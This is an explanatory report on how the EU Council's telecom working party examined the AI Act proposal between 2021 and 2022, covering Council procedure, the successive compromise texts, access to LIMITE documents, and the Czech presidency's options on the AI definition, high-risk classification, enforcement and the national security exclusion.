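# The EU Council's Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society and the making of the AI Act

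## What the working party is and where it sits in the Council

The Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, shortened in the Council to WP TELECOM or WP TELE, is a group of national officials who examine draft EU laws on telecoms and digital policy. They work for the Council of the European Union, the institution in which ministers from the 27 member states make laws together with the elected European Parliament. Between April 2021 and November 2022, the group examined the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Portugal, Slovenia, France and Czechia chaired the group in turn during that time, and each influenced the text.

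### The ladder a proposal climbs

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making law, in which the Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text. The Council of the EU (2018) describes the stages in its *Handbook of the Presidency*, a non-binding guide that its secretariat writes for governments about to take over the Council presidency.

1. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal and sends it to the Council and the Parliament.
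2. A working party of national officials reads the proposal article by article and looks for compromises. The presidency, meaning the member state that chairs most Council meetings for six months, turns the officials' comments into a redraft, the compromise text.
3. The Committee of Permanent Representatives, or Coreper (short for its French name), takes up what the officials could not settle and prepares the ministers' meeting. It sits in two halves. Telecom files go to Coreper I, where the deputy ambassadors to the EU meet, usually on Wednesdays.
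4. Ministers decide in the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (TTE Council), one of the ten subject formations in which the Council meets. On a bill still under negotiation they can adopt a general approach. This is the Council's agreed position, and the presidency uses it as a mandate for talks with the Parliament.
5. In trilogues, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council presidency and the Commission meet to work out a single text, which the Parliament and the Council then each have to adopt.

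When a technical difficulty comes up in Coreper, the chair can send the file back down to the working party. Annex V to the Council's Rules of Procedure, which sets out the Council's working methods, limits such returns to "precise, well-defined problems". The working party also stays involved once a law reaches trilogues, the last stage. The first item on the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2021) for 26 October 2021 was a presidency report on the first trilogue on the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. The second item was the AI Act, which was still at its first stage.

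Coreper can agree a mandate for trilogues without ministers. In a 2022 Coreper record, the Council noted that the committee had agreed a revised mandate for talks on persistent organic pollutants. At the same stage, the committee was preparing a consumer credit directive for a possible general approach by ministers. A general approach carries more political weight than a Coreper mandate because ministers adopt it themselves, and they must deliberate on draft laws in public.

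### Legal basis and remit

Under Article 19(3) of the Council's Rules of Procedure (Council of the EU, 2024, consolidated version), Coreper sets up or approves each working party to do preparatory work "defined in advance". The Council's secretariat keeps a public list of these groups, and only a group on the list may meet as a preparatory body of the Council. *Council Preparatory Bodies* (Council of the EU, 2026), the list of 9 July 2026, includes WP TELECOM as entry H.5 in the transport, telecommunications and energy group, between the working parties on intermodal transport and postal services. The entry is a single line, with no sub-areas and no footnote pointing to a mandate.

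Five years after the AI Act proposal, no body on that list has artificial intelligence in its name. This is because, under the list's introductory notes, important new technical proposals that need specific expertise should as a rule go to the competent existing working party. If necessary, the secretariat may list a sub-area instead of creating a new group. Working parties also cover any other matter within their general scope, whether or not the list mentions it, and "information society" is broad enough to include AI.

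The rule explains why the Council created no new group for AI, but it explains less well why the proposal went to WP TELECOM. The proposal could have gone to other groups on the list. The AI Act takes many of its mechanisms from product safety law, and there is a Working Party on Technical Harmonisation. The Act also regulates police use of AI, and there are working parties on law enforcement and on data protection. The presidency decides which group examines a proposal, and that largely determines which ambassadors or deputies and which ministers handle it next. Files from WP TELECOM go to Coreper I and then to the telecom ministers, while files from the law enforcement group go to Coreper II, where the ambassadors themselves sit, and then to the justice and home affairs ministers.

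Much of the group's work has nothing to do with AI. Its agenda for 22 January 2026 included the results of a world telecommunication development conference in Baku and a UN-level meeting on the information society in New York. On 7 May 2026 the officials examined the general and final provisions of the Digital Networks Act, a proposed law on telecom networks, and the Commission presented an action plan on security against drones. AI policy appears on the agendas alongside such items. The Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025) for 29 April 2025 covers cloud and AI development policy and the application of the AI Act alongside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

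### Attachés and experts

Each member state sends a delegation, which can include attachés based in Brussels and experts from the capital. Attachés work at their country's permanent representation, in effect its embassy to the EU, where each follows one policy field. Many are on secondment from ministries; Bulgaria's Ministry of Labour and Social Policy describes the members of another group, the Working Party on Social Questions, this way on its page *Preparatory bodies of the Council*. The experts work in national ministries and attend when a file needs their specialism. Both attachés and experts speak on instructions from their governments. The presidency handbook calls the two line-ups the "Brussels configuration" and the "capitals configuration" for foreign policy groups, and the same distinction helps in reading WP TELECOM's agendas.

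Those agendas come under two headings. Some convene the working party as such, and others convene only the "Attachés of the Working Party". The contrast was plain in the summer of 2026, when Cyprus handed the presidency to Ireland:

| Date | Who met | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | Attachés only | Commission information on the EU's digital targets and on its digital dialogues with the United States and Taiwan; handover between presidencies |
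| 2 July 2026 | Full working party | Irish priorities; Articles 13 to 24 of a regulation on mobile satellite services; possibly the radio spectrum chapters of the Digital Networks Act |

The attachés' agenda for 30 June contains no legislative text, while the full meeting's agenda for 2 July lists numbered articles for officials to work through. Meetings on AI were divided the same way. On 5 October 2021 the full working party examined Articles 24 to 39 of the AI Act proposal, according to the Council's notice for that day. On 23 September 2025, with the Act in force, the attachés met without the wider group to discuss its implementation. They heard from the Danish standards body, the Commission's AI Office and the chair of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The division in these agendas is a habit, and Article 19 does not reserve drafting work for full meetings.

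### The chair, the secretariat and the Commission

Under Article 19(4), the member state that chairs a formation of ministers normally also supplies the chairs of that formation's working parties. WP TELECOM is not on the July 2026 list of bodies with a fixed chair, so its chair changes every 1 January and 1 July. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), presidencies come in groups of three that share an 18-month programme. In the same rules, "the Presidency" can mean any person who chairs a Council body, so the Presidency's view in a working party document is often the view of an official in Brussels, not a minister.

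The chair has considerable procedural power under Article 20, which lets the presidency fix the order of items, limit speaking time, set a date for written amendments and ask delegations with the same position to pick one speaker. The chair has to be neutral, and a separate delegate speaks for the presidency's own country. The handbook warns chairs that presenting their own government's views "seriously compromises" their authority. It also says that a presidency facing a stalemate may have to suggest compromises and that this "inevitably" involves political choices, so a chair who treats every speaker fairly can still shape the law through what goes into the next draft.

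The General Secretariat, the Council's permanent staff, provides continuity between presidencies. Its officials brief the chair before meetings, write the reports that go up to Coreper and keep the records. They also send out the agendas and documents, generally at least a week ahead, although the notice for 26 October 2021 is dated only five days before the meeting. The Council's Legal Service, which is part of the secretariat but gives independent opinions, sends a representative to answer legal questions. Secretariat staff also draft compromise proposals. According to the handbook, they are involved to "varying degrees" in the content as well as the wording, so a text circulated as the presidency's may owe a fair amount to permanent staff.

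The Commission has no vote in the Council, but its officials come to the working party to explain and defend their proposal. They present the impact assessment, which is the Commission's study of the proposal's likely effects, and the presidency may also invite them to the chair's preparatory briefing. The notices from October 2021 carry the line "1+0 (Presidency and Commission 1+1)", which appears to allow one person for each delegation and two each for the presidency and the Commission. Ministers generally need unanimity to change a proposal if the Commission refuses to amend it, so delegations have a reason to care whether its officials would accept a change.

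### How the group reaches a conclusion

The working party does not vote or make final decisions. The chair may hold an informal poll, and at the end of a meeting concludes which points look settled, which raise political or cross-cutting questions for Coreper, and which need another meeting. Formal minutes are unnecessary in principle, because discussion of a draft law usually leads to the next compromise text.

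Under Annex V, most interventions should last no more than two minutes, and full table rounds, in which every delegation speaks in turn, are ruled out except in exceptional circumstances. Delegations that dislike a passage should offer replacement wording in writing, and those that agree should stay quiet, because "silence shall be taken as agreement in principle" unless the chair indicates otherwise. These rules save hours in a room with 27 delegations, but they can also make it hard for the chair to tell a government that has no settled view yet from one that supports the text.

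The chair measures support against the vote that ministers could hold later. For most EU laws, the AI Act among them, ministers need a qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page gives two conditions, and a text has to meet both:

- at least 55% of member states vote in favour, which is 15 of the 27;
- those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

Thirteen states can therefore stop a text whatever their size. A smaller group can do so if it has at least four members representing more than 35% of the population, so three large countries cannot block a law alone. A minister's abstention counts as a vote against, although a delegation's silence in the working party helps a compromise along. A careful chair will want to know which silent delegations would vote yes, and the handbook encourages chairs to sound them out between meetings, one by one or in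 small groups.

When the chair thinks the group has done what it can, the presidency asks for a place on Coreper's agenda. Annex V requires a reasonable prospect that Coreper will make progress or at least clarify positions. Under Article 21, unless the matter is urgent, a draft law must wait for a later Coreper meeting if the working party has not finished with it five working days before the meeting.

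Coreper's agenda has two parts. Part I lists the "I" items, on which the working party has already agreed and which the ambassadors or their deputies approve without debate. If a delegation objects, the item comes off the agenda or moves to Part II for discussion. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) of the Coreper meetings of 18 and 20 May 2022 covers all the "I" items in a single sentence before the discussion items.

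Ministers have a similar system with different letters. They approve "A" items without discussion and debate "B" items. If a minister or the Commission asks to withdraw an "A" item, it comes off the agenda unless the Council decides otherwise. In another record from that year, the Council of the EU (2022) noted that Coreper had agreed to send ministers a change to the rules on written votes "as an A item". Some routine business goes forward as an "I/A" item, for approval without debate first in Coreper and then in the Council. One example is the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025), which updated the population figures for qualified majority votes in 2026.

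An "A" item on the ministers' agenda is good evidence that the agreement was reached below ministerial level. A "B" item is weaker evidence that ministers settled anything, because Coreper can also list a text it has already fully agreed among the matters for discussion, which the handbook calls a "false 'B' item".

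## How the working party examined the AI Act proposal, April 2021 to November 2022

WP TELECOM met on the AI Act at least 32 times. The first meeting took place on 22 April 2021, a day after the Commission adopted its proposal, and the last on 8 November 2022, ten days before Coreper approved the result. Portugal chaired five of these meetings, Slovenia nine, France twelve and Czechia six. The total comes from dates in reports, cover notes and agendas, so the real number may be higher. Coreper's note to ministers of 25 November 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), does not mention a meeting that the Council had convened for 20 July 2022 so that Czechia could present its second compromise text. There were also at least seven workshops in 2021. Most of the papers share the title of the draft law, so readers can distinguish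 them only by date and presidency.

### The drafting cycle

The working party examined the proposal in rounds. Commission officials presented a batch of articles and delegates questioned them. The presidency then asked all delegations for written comments and replacement wording by a set date, redrafted the articles from the replies, and put the new text on the agenda of a later meeting, where the next round began. The presidency also spoke to governments one at a time. The Czech presidency cited these "bilateral contacts", along with the written comments, as a source for the redraft in its cover note to the fourth compromise text (Council of the EU, 19 October 2022).

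The Commission proposed that the data for training and testing high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's heaviest requirements, must be "free of errors and complete". Its officials presented the chapter containing this rule in the spring of 2021. In June, Portugal told Coreper in the Council of the EU's first progress report on the file (2021) that many delegations found the requirements vague. In November, Slovenia wrote in the Council of the EU's second progress report (2021) that the standard for data looked almost impossible to meet in most scenarios, and that a number of delegations wanted it to be an aim instead of an absolute duty.

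France then added "to the best extent possible" before the phrase in a Council of the EU compromise text of 13 January 2022, and the group discussed the change on 18 January. In June, in the Council of the EU's consolidated text (2022), France updated a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to explain the softer wording. Adding and explaining this wording took about a year and involved three presidencies.

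### Portugal and Slovenia

Portugal had about ten weeks of its presidency left when the proposal arrived. The Commission gave the working party a general presentation on 22 April and presented its impact assessment on 6 May. At three more meetings, on 20 and 28 May and 9 June, it presented the requirements for high-risk systems, the transparency duties, the codes of conduct and the definition of an AI system. A workshop on 8 June covered the Act's relationship to other EU laws and the role of technical standards.

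In its progress report of 18 June, Portugal found general support for the proposal's objectives. It also reported that delegations had sent "very limited written input" and that most needed time to develop a national position. The finding therefore deserves little weight, since some of the apparent support may only have been a lack of objections.

Slovenia led the working party through the whole text in eight meetings between 6 July and 16 November 2021. It also ran five online workshops on the same topics so that experts from national capitals could question the Commission at greater length. In October, it asked for written comments on the first 29 articles.

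The sources disagree on when it asked. Slovenia's progress report gives 5 October, and the French paper of January 2022 gives 12 October. The group met on both days, so the chair may have announced the request at one meeting and followed it up at the other. The deadline was 26 October, which left governments two or three weeks. (Another date from that month is just as loose: Slovenia put an informal meeting of telecom ministers on 15 October, and the Netherlands put it on 14 October.)

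Slovenia counted replies from 18 member states, but the secretariat's two tables of 18 November list 19. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists 17, and the Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) adds Hungary and Ireland.

Slovenia used these replies to redraft Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, which cover the scope, the definitions, the banned practices and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The page for the Austrian Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) lists the new text, dated 29 November, among the papers for the 30 November meeting, so delegates had a day to read it. Coreper had received a summary a week earlier, in the progress report. Detailed discussion began on 11 January 2022, when France was in the chair.

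### What the governments wrote

Delegations replied on a form. The secretariat supplied a table with the Commission's text in the first column, and officials put replacement wording in the second and their reasons in the third. They could not add or remove rows, because the secretariat later merged all the replies into one document. Denmark's reply, which the secretariat circulated on 3 November 2021 in another Council of the EU paper called *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), has entries like these, shortened:

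| Commission proposal | Drafting suggestion | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3): the Act does not apply to AI systems for exclusively military purposes | Also exclude AI that anyone, public or private, develops or uses in relation to defence or national security | Denmark wants a clear exclusion of national security and points to similar wording in another draft law, on cybersecurity |
| Article 3(1): an AI system is software that uses techniques listed in Annex I and generates outputs for objectives that humans define | Add that the software "operates with a level of autonomy" | Without this, the definition takes in common statistical systems that have existed for decades |

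Slovenia's redraft addressed both of Denmark's concerns, but in different words. It explicitly excluded national security and narrowed the definition of AI to systems that can determine how to reach human-defined objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". Other governments had asked for much the same, so the similarity does not show that Denmark's wording decided either point.

Many entries were less complete than Denmark's. Slovakia entered a general scrutiny reservation, meaning that it had not finished examining the text, and complained that the short deadline and the number of articles had kept it from preparing replacement wording. It also asked for a legal opinion on whether the treaties allowed the EU to regulate areas such as justice and public security. The Netherlands, which had only a caretaker government, urged the Council to put quality before speed. Czechia, whose officials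 would be chairing the group and drafting the law eight months later, still doubted that a single law for all sectors was the right approach.

The French entry shows how the Commission's answers in meetings led to drafting proposals. France had asked whether prisons count as publicly accessible spaces, where the Act restricts police use of live facial recognition, and the Commission had replied that they do not. France then proposed a sentence for the recitals to put that answer in the law.

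In a second round, 21 states commented on Articles 30 to 85 by 11 February 2022, according to the cover page of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Germany is not listed in either round. Its officials could still speak in the meetings or write separately, so its absence from the tables is weak evidence about its influence. The secretariat used the same method for the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a revision of the Act, merging comments from 21 states, including Germany, into a similar table.

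### France and Czechia

France redrafted the rest of the Act in batches, out of numerical order. Most of the dates below come from the file on the proposal, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), in the Austrian Parliament's public database.

| Date of text | Presidency | Part of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenia | Articles 1–7, Annexes I–III |
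| 13 January 2022 | France | Articles 8–15, Annex IV |
| 3 February | France | Articles 16–29 |
| 15 February | France | Articles 40–52 |
| 7 March | France | Articles 53–55a |
| 4 April | France | Justice and home affairs provisions |
| 25 April | France | Articles 30–39 and 59–62 |
| 3 May | France | Articles 70–85 |
| 6 May | France | Articles 56–58a and 63–69 |
| 13 May | France | New articles on general-purpose AI |
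| 15 June | France | First compromise, consolidated |
| 15 July | Czechia | Second compromise |
| 7 September | Czechia | Third compromise, Articles 1–29, Annexes I–IV |
| 23 September | Czechia | Third compromise, general-purpose AI, Articles 30–85, Annexes V–IX |
| 19 October | Czechia | Fourth compromise |
| 3 November | Czechia | Text for Coreper |
| 11 November | Czechia | Final text |

Delegations often had less than a week to study a new text: five days in January, three in April and two in June. Presidencies also reversed their own changes. The French presidency had altered Article 54 in a way that created a new legal ground for collecting personal data, but removed the change in the consolidated text because a court might have found it incompatible with the GDPR.

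In the Council of the EU's third progress report (2022), dated 16 May, France listed a long series of redrafts, but some old problems were still open. Some states still found the definition of an AI system too broad, a point delegations had raised in June 2021, even though Slovenia had already redrafted it once. France also listed the governance of the Act, the police provisions, the Commission's powers to update the annexes, and overlaps with other laws as open problems. The three progress reports are a good guide to which subjects were causing trouble, but they are less reliable on how much, because each presidency was describing its own drafting and wrote "some delegations" or "many delegations" without naming them.

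Czechia began on 5 July 2022 with a debate on a policy options paper and used the outcome to write the second compromise. Delegations had until 2 September to comment, according to the form for the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The working party then examined the third compromise in two halves, on 22 and 29 September.

The presidency then gradually narrowed its requests for comments. After the September meetings it wanted written comments only on the points that delegations "felt most strongly about". For 25 October it invited them to name any outstanding issues with the fourth compromise. That text used underlining for changes since the third compromise, and bold type and strikethrough for changes since the Commission's proposal, so delegates could check the latest edits without rereading the whole Act. The Council of the EU's agenda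 for 8 November lists only a "Presentation of Coreper text". Governments sent final written remarks, and the final version is dated 11 November.

### Justice and home affairs officials

The Act covers the use of AI by police, border authorities and courts, which telecom attachés do not usually deal with. Interior and justice officials started their own discussion early. In May 2021 Portugal sent delegations a paper on high-risk AI and internal security. Statewatch's *EU: Council sets the scene to weaken proposed safeguards* quotes the paper's argument that safeguards should be balanced with the ability of the police to use and develop AI. Justice and home affairs ministers exchanged views on the Act on 8 June.

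The two groups of officials first discussed the text together at an online workshop on 30 September 2021, which Slovenia opened to experts from both fields. They covered the definition of an AI system, the costs and procedures the Act would create for police and justice authorities, and live biometric identification in public spaces.

France went further and gave interior and justice ministries a meeting of the working party itself. In its paper of 4 April, France explained that these ministries were already supposed to feed their views into the national comments, but that it wanted to give them another opportunity (Council of the EU, *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022). The paper listed provisions in 13 articles and two annexes that directly affected the ministries' work, and redrafted some of them. One change allowed police in urgent cases to skip the conformity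 assessment, the check that a high-risk system must normally pass before use, and ask for permission afterwards. These provisions were the only substantive item on the agenda for 7 April (Council of the EU, *Convocation et ordre du jour provisoire*, 2022). According to France's progress report, justice and home affairs "experts" attended the meeting, but France's June text refers to attachés.

Telecom officials kept control of the drafting afterwards, as the changes to the rules on biometric identification show. Slovenia had deleted "remote" from "remote biometric identification" because it could find no clear way to define the word. In April France added a clause that let police use live identification on a person who refuses or is unable to give their identity, and put it in square brackets to mark it for further discussion. In October Czechia restored "remote" to remove doubt about whether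 the term included fingerprint systems. This made France's clause unnecessary, so Czechia deleted it.

It is hard to measure how much the interior and justice officials changed the text. France's May report describes several amendments that gave police more flexibility, made after a meeting with these officials. But telecom delegations had brought similar demands to the group months earlier. In its autumn 2021 comments, France asked that the Act not stop security forces from adapting their AI tools to criminals' use of AI. Some delegations wanted a separate law or chapter for law enforcement, but France reported that the "vast majority" preferred to keep a single set of rules.

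### LIMITE papers and access to documents

The progress reports, compromise texts and national comments were all marked LIMITE, which means that officials may share them within the EU institutions and national administrations but may not publish them without permission. LIMITE is not a security classification. The tables of comments also carry a warning that they are for "a specific community of recipients".

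Outsiders could still follow part of the work. The Austrian Parliament's database listed the dates of meetings and the titles of texts. In January 2022 the Council released the table of comments from 17 states, with some passages replaced by the word "DELETED". Campaign groups put other papers online. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, published Slovenia's progress report with its own *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement*. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, hosts the table of comments from February 2022. In the trade press, Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* described the second compromise before the meeting where it was due to be presented to delegations.

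The Council defends confidentiality on the grounds that officials need room to negotiate. A government may find it harder to give up its first position once it has published it, and lobbyists can press wavering delegations. The comments on the AI Act give this argument some support, since Denmark called its remarks preliminary and the Netherlands was writing under a government that had resigned.

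After an inquiry into how the Council makes laws, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, had found in 2018 that the Council committed maladministration by not systematically recording which governments took which positions in its preparatory bodies and by using the LIMITE marking too widely. O'Reilly argued that citizens could not hold their own government to account for its part in a law if they could not find out what it had asked for.

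The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled on the Council's argument in *De Capitani v Council* (T-163/21). Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, had asked for working party papers on a draft law about corporate tax transparency. The Council refused to release some of them, saying that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. On 25 January 2023 the court annulled the refusal. It held that proposing and discussing amendments is a normal part of lawmaking, and that a paper is not sensitive merely because it comes from a working party or records a provisional position. The Council can still withhold a legislative document, but it has to show that disclosure would cause a specific and foreseeable harm.

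The judgment came seven weeks after ministers had adopted their position on the AI Act, too late to affect the working party's examination. During the 19 months of that examination, subscribers to the Brussels trade press could read about a compromise text that most citizens could not see. The Council's document site now carries Denmark's comments in full, with the LIMITE marking still on the first page.

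## How four disputed points were redrafted under the Czech presidency

In June 2022, two weeks before Czechia took over the chair, its officials picked out four disputes for governments to settle: the definition of an AI system, the classification of systems as high-risk, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. The Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022) lists numbered options for each, which delegations could combine. Delegations stated their preferences in the working party on 5 July.

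In its cover note of 23 September, a Council of the EU document, Czechia said it had put the options with "the widest support" into its July draft. It gave no figures and named no countries. Delegations were also choosing among options that the chair had written, none of which would have widened the definition of AI beyond the Commission's version or brought national security back under the law.

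### The definition of an AI system

The definition in Article 3(1) decides which programs the Act can cover at all. Under the Commission's proposal, a program was an AI system if it could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that humans had set, and if its developers had used a technique from Annex I. The annex had three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, in which a system learns from data;
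- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply stored expert knowledge to particular cases;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Slovenia limited the definition of AI to systems that work out how to reach their objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". It explained in the Council of the EU draft of 29 November 2021 that this was meant to exclude "more traditional software systems". France kept the wording, but many governments still found the definition too broad. "We don't even have a definition of artificial intelligence," said Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, quoted in Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act*.

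Czechia offered four ways forward:

- Option 0: go back to the Commission's definition.
- Option 1: keep Slovenia's wording.
- Option 2: cover only systems developed through machine learning and knowledge-based approaches.
- Option 3: cover only machine learning.

The final text of November 2022 adopted Option 2. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "elements of autonomy" and infers how to reach the objectives it is given, using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. The system's outputs influence its environment.

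A simple tax calculator shows how much the versions differ. A programmer has written the tax bands and rates into it as fixed rules. The user enters an income, and the program returns the tax due.

| Version | What makes a program AI | Is the calculator AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 (option 0) | A technique from Annex I, and outputs for human-defined objectives | Unclear, because fixed tax rules might count as a "logic- and knowledge-based" approach |
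| Slovenia, November 2021 (option 1) | It must also work out how to reach the objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling | Probably not, unless applying a rule to an income counts as "reasoning" |
| Option 2 | Machine learning or knowledge-based approaches | Probably not, but it depends on what "knowledge-based" means |
| Option 3 | Machine learning | No |
| Final text, November 2022 | Inference using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | No, because recital 6 excludes it |

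Recital 6 says that a system is not AI if it automatically executes "rules defined solely by natural persons". This excludes a simple calculator, but a more elaborate tax program is harder to classify. If experts write the tax rules into a knowledge base and a separate inference engine combines them to answer a taxpayer's question, recital 6 seems to exclude the program because people wrote all the rules. Recital 6b, however, gives expert systems and inference engines as examples of AI techniques, and says that human experts usually encode the knowledge. A lawyer could argue that an inference engine does more than execute rules because it draws new conclusions, but neither recital makes that distinction.

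The definition also narrowed less than Coreper's cover note to ministers suggests. Czechia deleted Annex I, including its group of statistical and optimisation methods, but recital 6a of the Council's final text lists most of those methods as examples of machine learning. One is logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for estimating how likely an outcome is. In 2021, Denmark had objected to covering common statistical systems that were decades old. Under the Council's text, a tax office that used logistic regression to choose which returns to audit would probably still be using AI.

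Deleting the annex removed the Commission's proposed power to update the list through delegated acts, which can amend parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Under the new Article 4, the Commission can only adopt implementing acts, which set out how to apply a law. A committee of national officials votes on the drafts, and the Parliament has no veto. The cover note says the Commission could "further specify and update techniques", but Article 4 only lets it "specify the technical elements" of the two approaches. Governments therefore gained influence over later changes at the expense of the Commission and the Parliament.

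In comments that the Council of the EU circulated, one delegation preferred the Slovenian and French wording to the narrower definition because the former followed the model of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In that model, a system takes in data, builds and refines a model of the problem, draws conclusions from it and acts on its surroundings. The delegation thought a definition should describe these properties directly.

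Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, had already warned that Slovenia's narrower definition could gradually lead to gaps in protection and fewer duties for designers, though they accepted that it could also give developers more clarity and lighter burdens, as governments wanted. The warning has some force, since a mistake in hand-written rules can cost a taxpayer as much as a mistake in a trained model. But a definition that covered every program with hand-written rules would have made the AI Act a general law on software, which few governments had asked for.

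The 2024 Act names no techniques in Article 3(1) and instead covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

### High-risk classification

Annex III lists uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that the Commission considered high-risk. In Slovenia's draft, every system with a listed use was automatically high-risk. Some governments objected that the broad wording would cover harmless tools, and Czechia divided the problem into three questions.

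The first question was whether to keep the list of high-risk uses as it was, delete uses, add uses or sharpen the wording. The final text does some of each. Compared with the Commission's proposal, it drops police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics and checks on travel documents, and adds critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. Slovenia had added insurance, a later draft removed it, and Czechia restored some specific insurance uses in October, as it noted in the Council's fourth compromise text.

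Czechia then asked whether a system on the list should always be high-risk. Option 0 kept the automatic rule. Option 1 added general criteria for significant risk, and providers (the companies or bodies that develop the systems) would assess themselves against them. Under option 2, a system that made a decision itself would always be high-risk, but one that only informed a human decision-maker would be high-risk only if its output could lead to a significant risk. Czechia suggested guidance on medical software as a starting point for judging how significant the information was.

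The test in the final Article 6(3) resembles option 2 but has a stricter default. It treats a listed system as high-risk unless the system's output is "purely accessory" to the action or decision and is therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Option 2 left information for a human outside the high-risk category unless it was significant.

A recruitment tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance involves profiling, which recital 32 says should not typically count as accessory. The recital gives translating text for information as an example of accessory use, so a tool that translates applicants' letters for that purpose would qualify. A tool that summarises the letters for a recruiter is less clear. Recital 32 treats an output as high-risk only when it has "a high degree of importance", but then explains this as meaning "not purely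 accessory". A summary could easily be more than accessory but less than highly important.

Providers would first judge for themselves whether the exception applied, because Article 6(3) does not require them to ask an authority. The Commission would have a year after the Act's entry into force to specify the exception in implementing acts, on which national officials would again vote. The exception's wording would determine whether a company had to meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, so it mattered a great deal to people who apply for jobs or loans.

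The last question was whether the Commission should be able to change the list of high-risk uses. Czechia's options were to keep the Commission's power to add uses, remove that power, or let the Commission delete uses as well. Governments chose the last option, which gave the Commission more power. The power to delete is in Article 7(3), although the cover note places it in Article 7(1), which covers only additions. Article 7(3) allows a deletion only if the system no longer poses significant risks and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection. When the Commission assesses those risks, it must also consider the benefits of the AI use, a criterion that was missing from Slovenia's draft.

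The 2024 Act keeps an exception in Article 6(3) but replaces "purely accessory" with four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. The exception does not cover any system that profiles people.

### Enforcement

Some governments doubted that 27 sets of national authorities would have the staff and expertise to enforce the Act across borders. Others wanted room for their own laws and administrative arrangements. The Czech presidency offered four options: leave the system as it was, help national authorities, strengthen the AI Board, or let the Commission investigate companies directly.

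| Czech option | Final text |
|---|---|
| 0: leave national authorities primarily in charge | Kept |
| 1: EU testing facilities | Article 68a: the Commission must designate at least one |
| 1: a central pool of experts | Article 68b: the Commission must provide for one if the AI Board asks |
| 1: an emergency procedure to speed up support at the request of (three) states | Not included |
| 2: a stronger AI Board | Articles 56 and 58: more tasks, and a chair from a member state |
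| 3: direct Commission investigations in exceptional cases | Not included |

According to the cover note, Article 68b obliges the Commission to set up a pool of experts, but the article applies only "upon request of the AI Board". Czechia had changed "may" to "shall" in October, so the Commission could not refuse a request. Governments might have to pay fees for the experts, which could discourage the smaller administrations that needed them most.

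The Board consists of one representative per member state. The Commission had proposed to chair it, but under the final text a national representative chairs it and the Commission attends without a vote. The Board can support cross-border investigations only if the national authorities concerned agree. Czechia had also suggested giving the Board tasks in assessing and monitoring notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. Article 58, which lists the Board's tasks, does not include these, but the Board must set up a subgroup in which the national authorities responsible for notified bodies can cooperate.

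Option 3 would have shifted the most power to Brussels, even though Czechia limited it to systems listed in Annex III and to "well-defined exceptional circumstances". Czechia warned that the option would need money and procedural safeguards. Without Option 3, the Commission's main role in individual cases is to settle disagreements. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified, normally within nine months. For banned practices, the periods are 30 and 60 days. The Commission cannot use this procedure to open a case that every national authority has ignored, so governments kept control over whether to investigate, although they had accepted shared expertise.

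The 2024 Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities but gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models.

### National security

Slovenia had added national security to the Commission's exclusion for military AI, and by June 2022 a "vast majority" of governments strongly supported the addition. What remained in dispute was its wording, and the options turned on a few words:

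- Option 0 excluded systems "developed or used exclusively" for military or national security purposes.
- Option 1 deleted "exclusively".
- Option 2 excluded systems that someone places on the market or puts into service exclusively for those purposes.
- Option 3 was option 2 without "exclusively".

Czechia warned that both options without "exclusively" could make it unclear which systems the law covered. Governments dropped the word anyway. The final Article 2(3) is closest to option 3, but its exclusion also covers the use of a system, "with or without modification", and applies whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. A second paragraph excludes systems outside the EU market whose output someone in the EU uses for such purposes. The cover note mentions only "an explicit reference" to the exclusion, which gives little idea of how broad it is.

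The words "if and insofar" limit the exclusion, as recital -12a explains. If a company sells a facial recognition system to both police forces and intelligence services, it must make the system comply with the Act. An intelligence service, or a private contractor working on the same activity, can still use the system for national security without following the Act. If a police force later takes over a system built only for intelligence work, the police must ensure that it complies. The Act still covers public security, but the article does not define the boundary between public and national security.

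Governments based the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. They also cited the operational needs of security services and the national rules that already apply to them. For military AI, they considered public international law a more appropriate framework.

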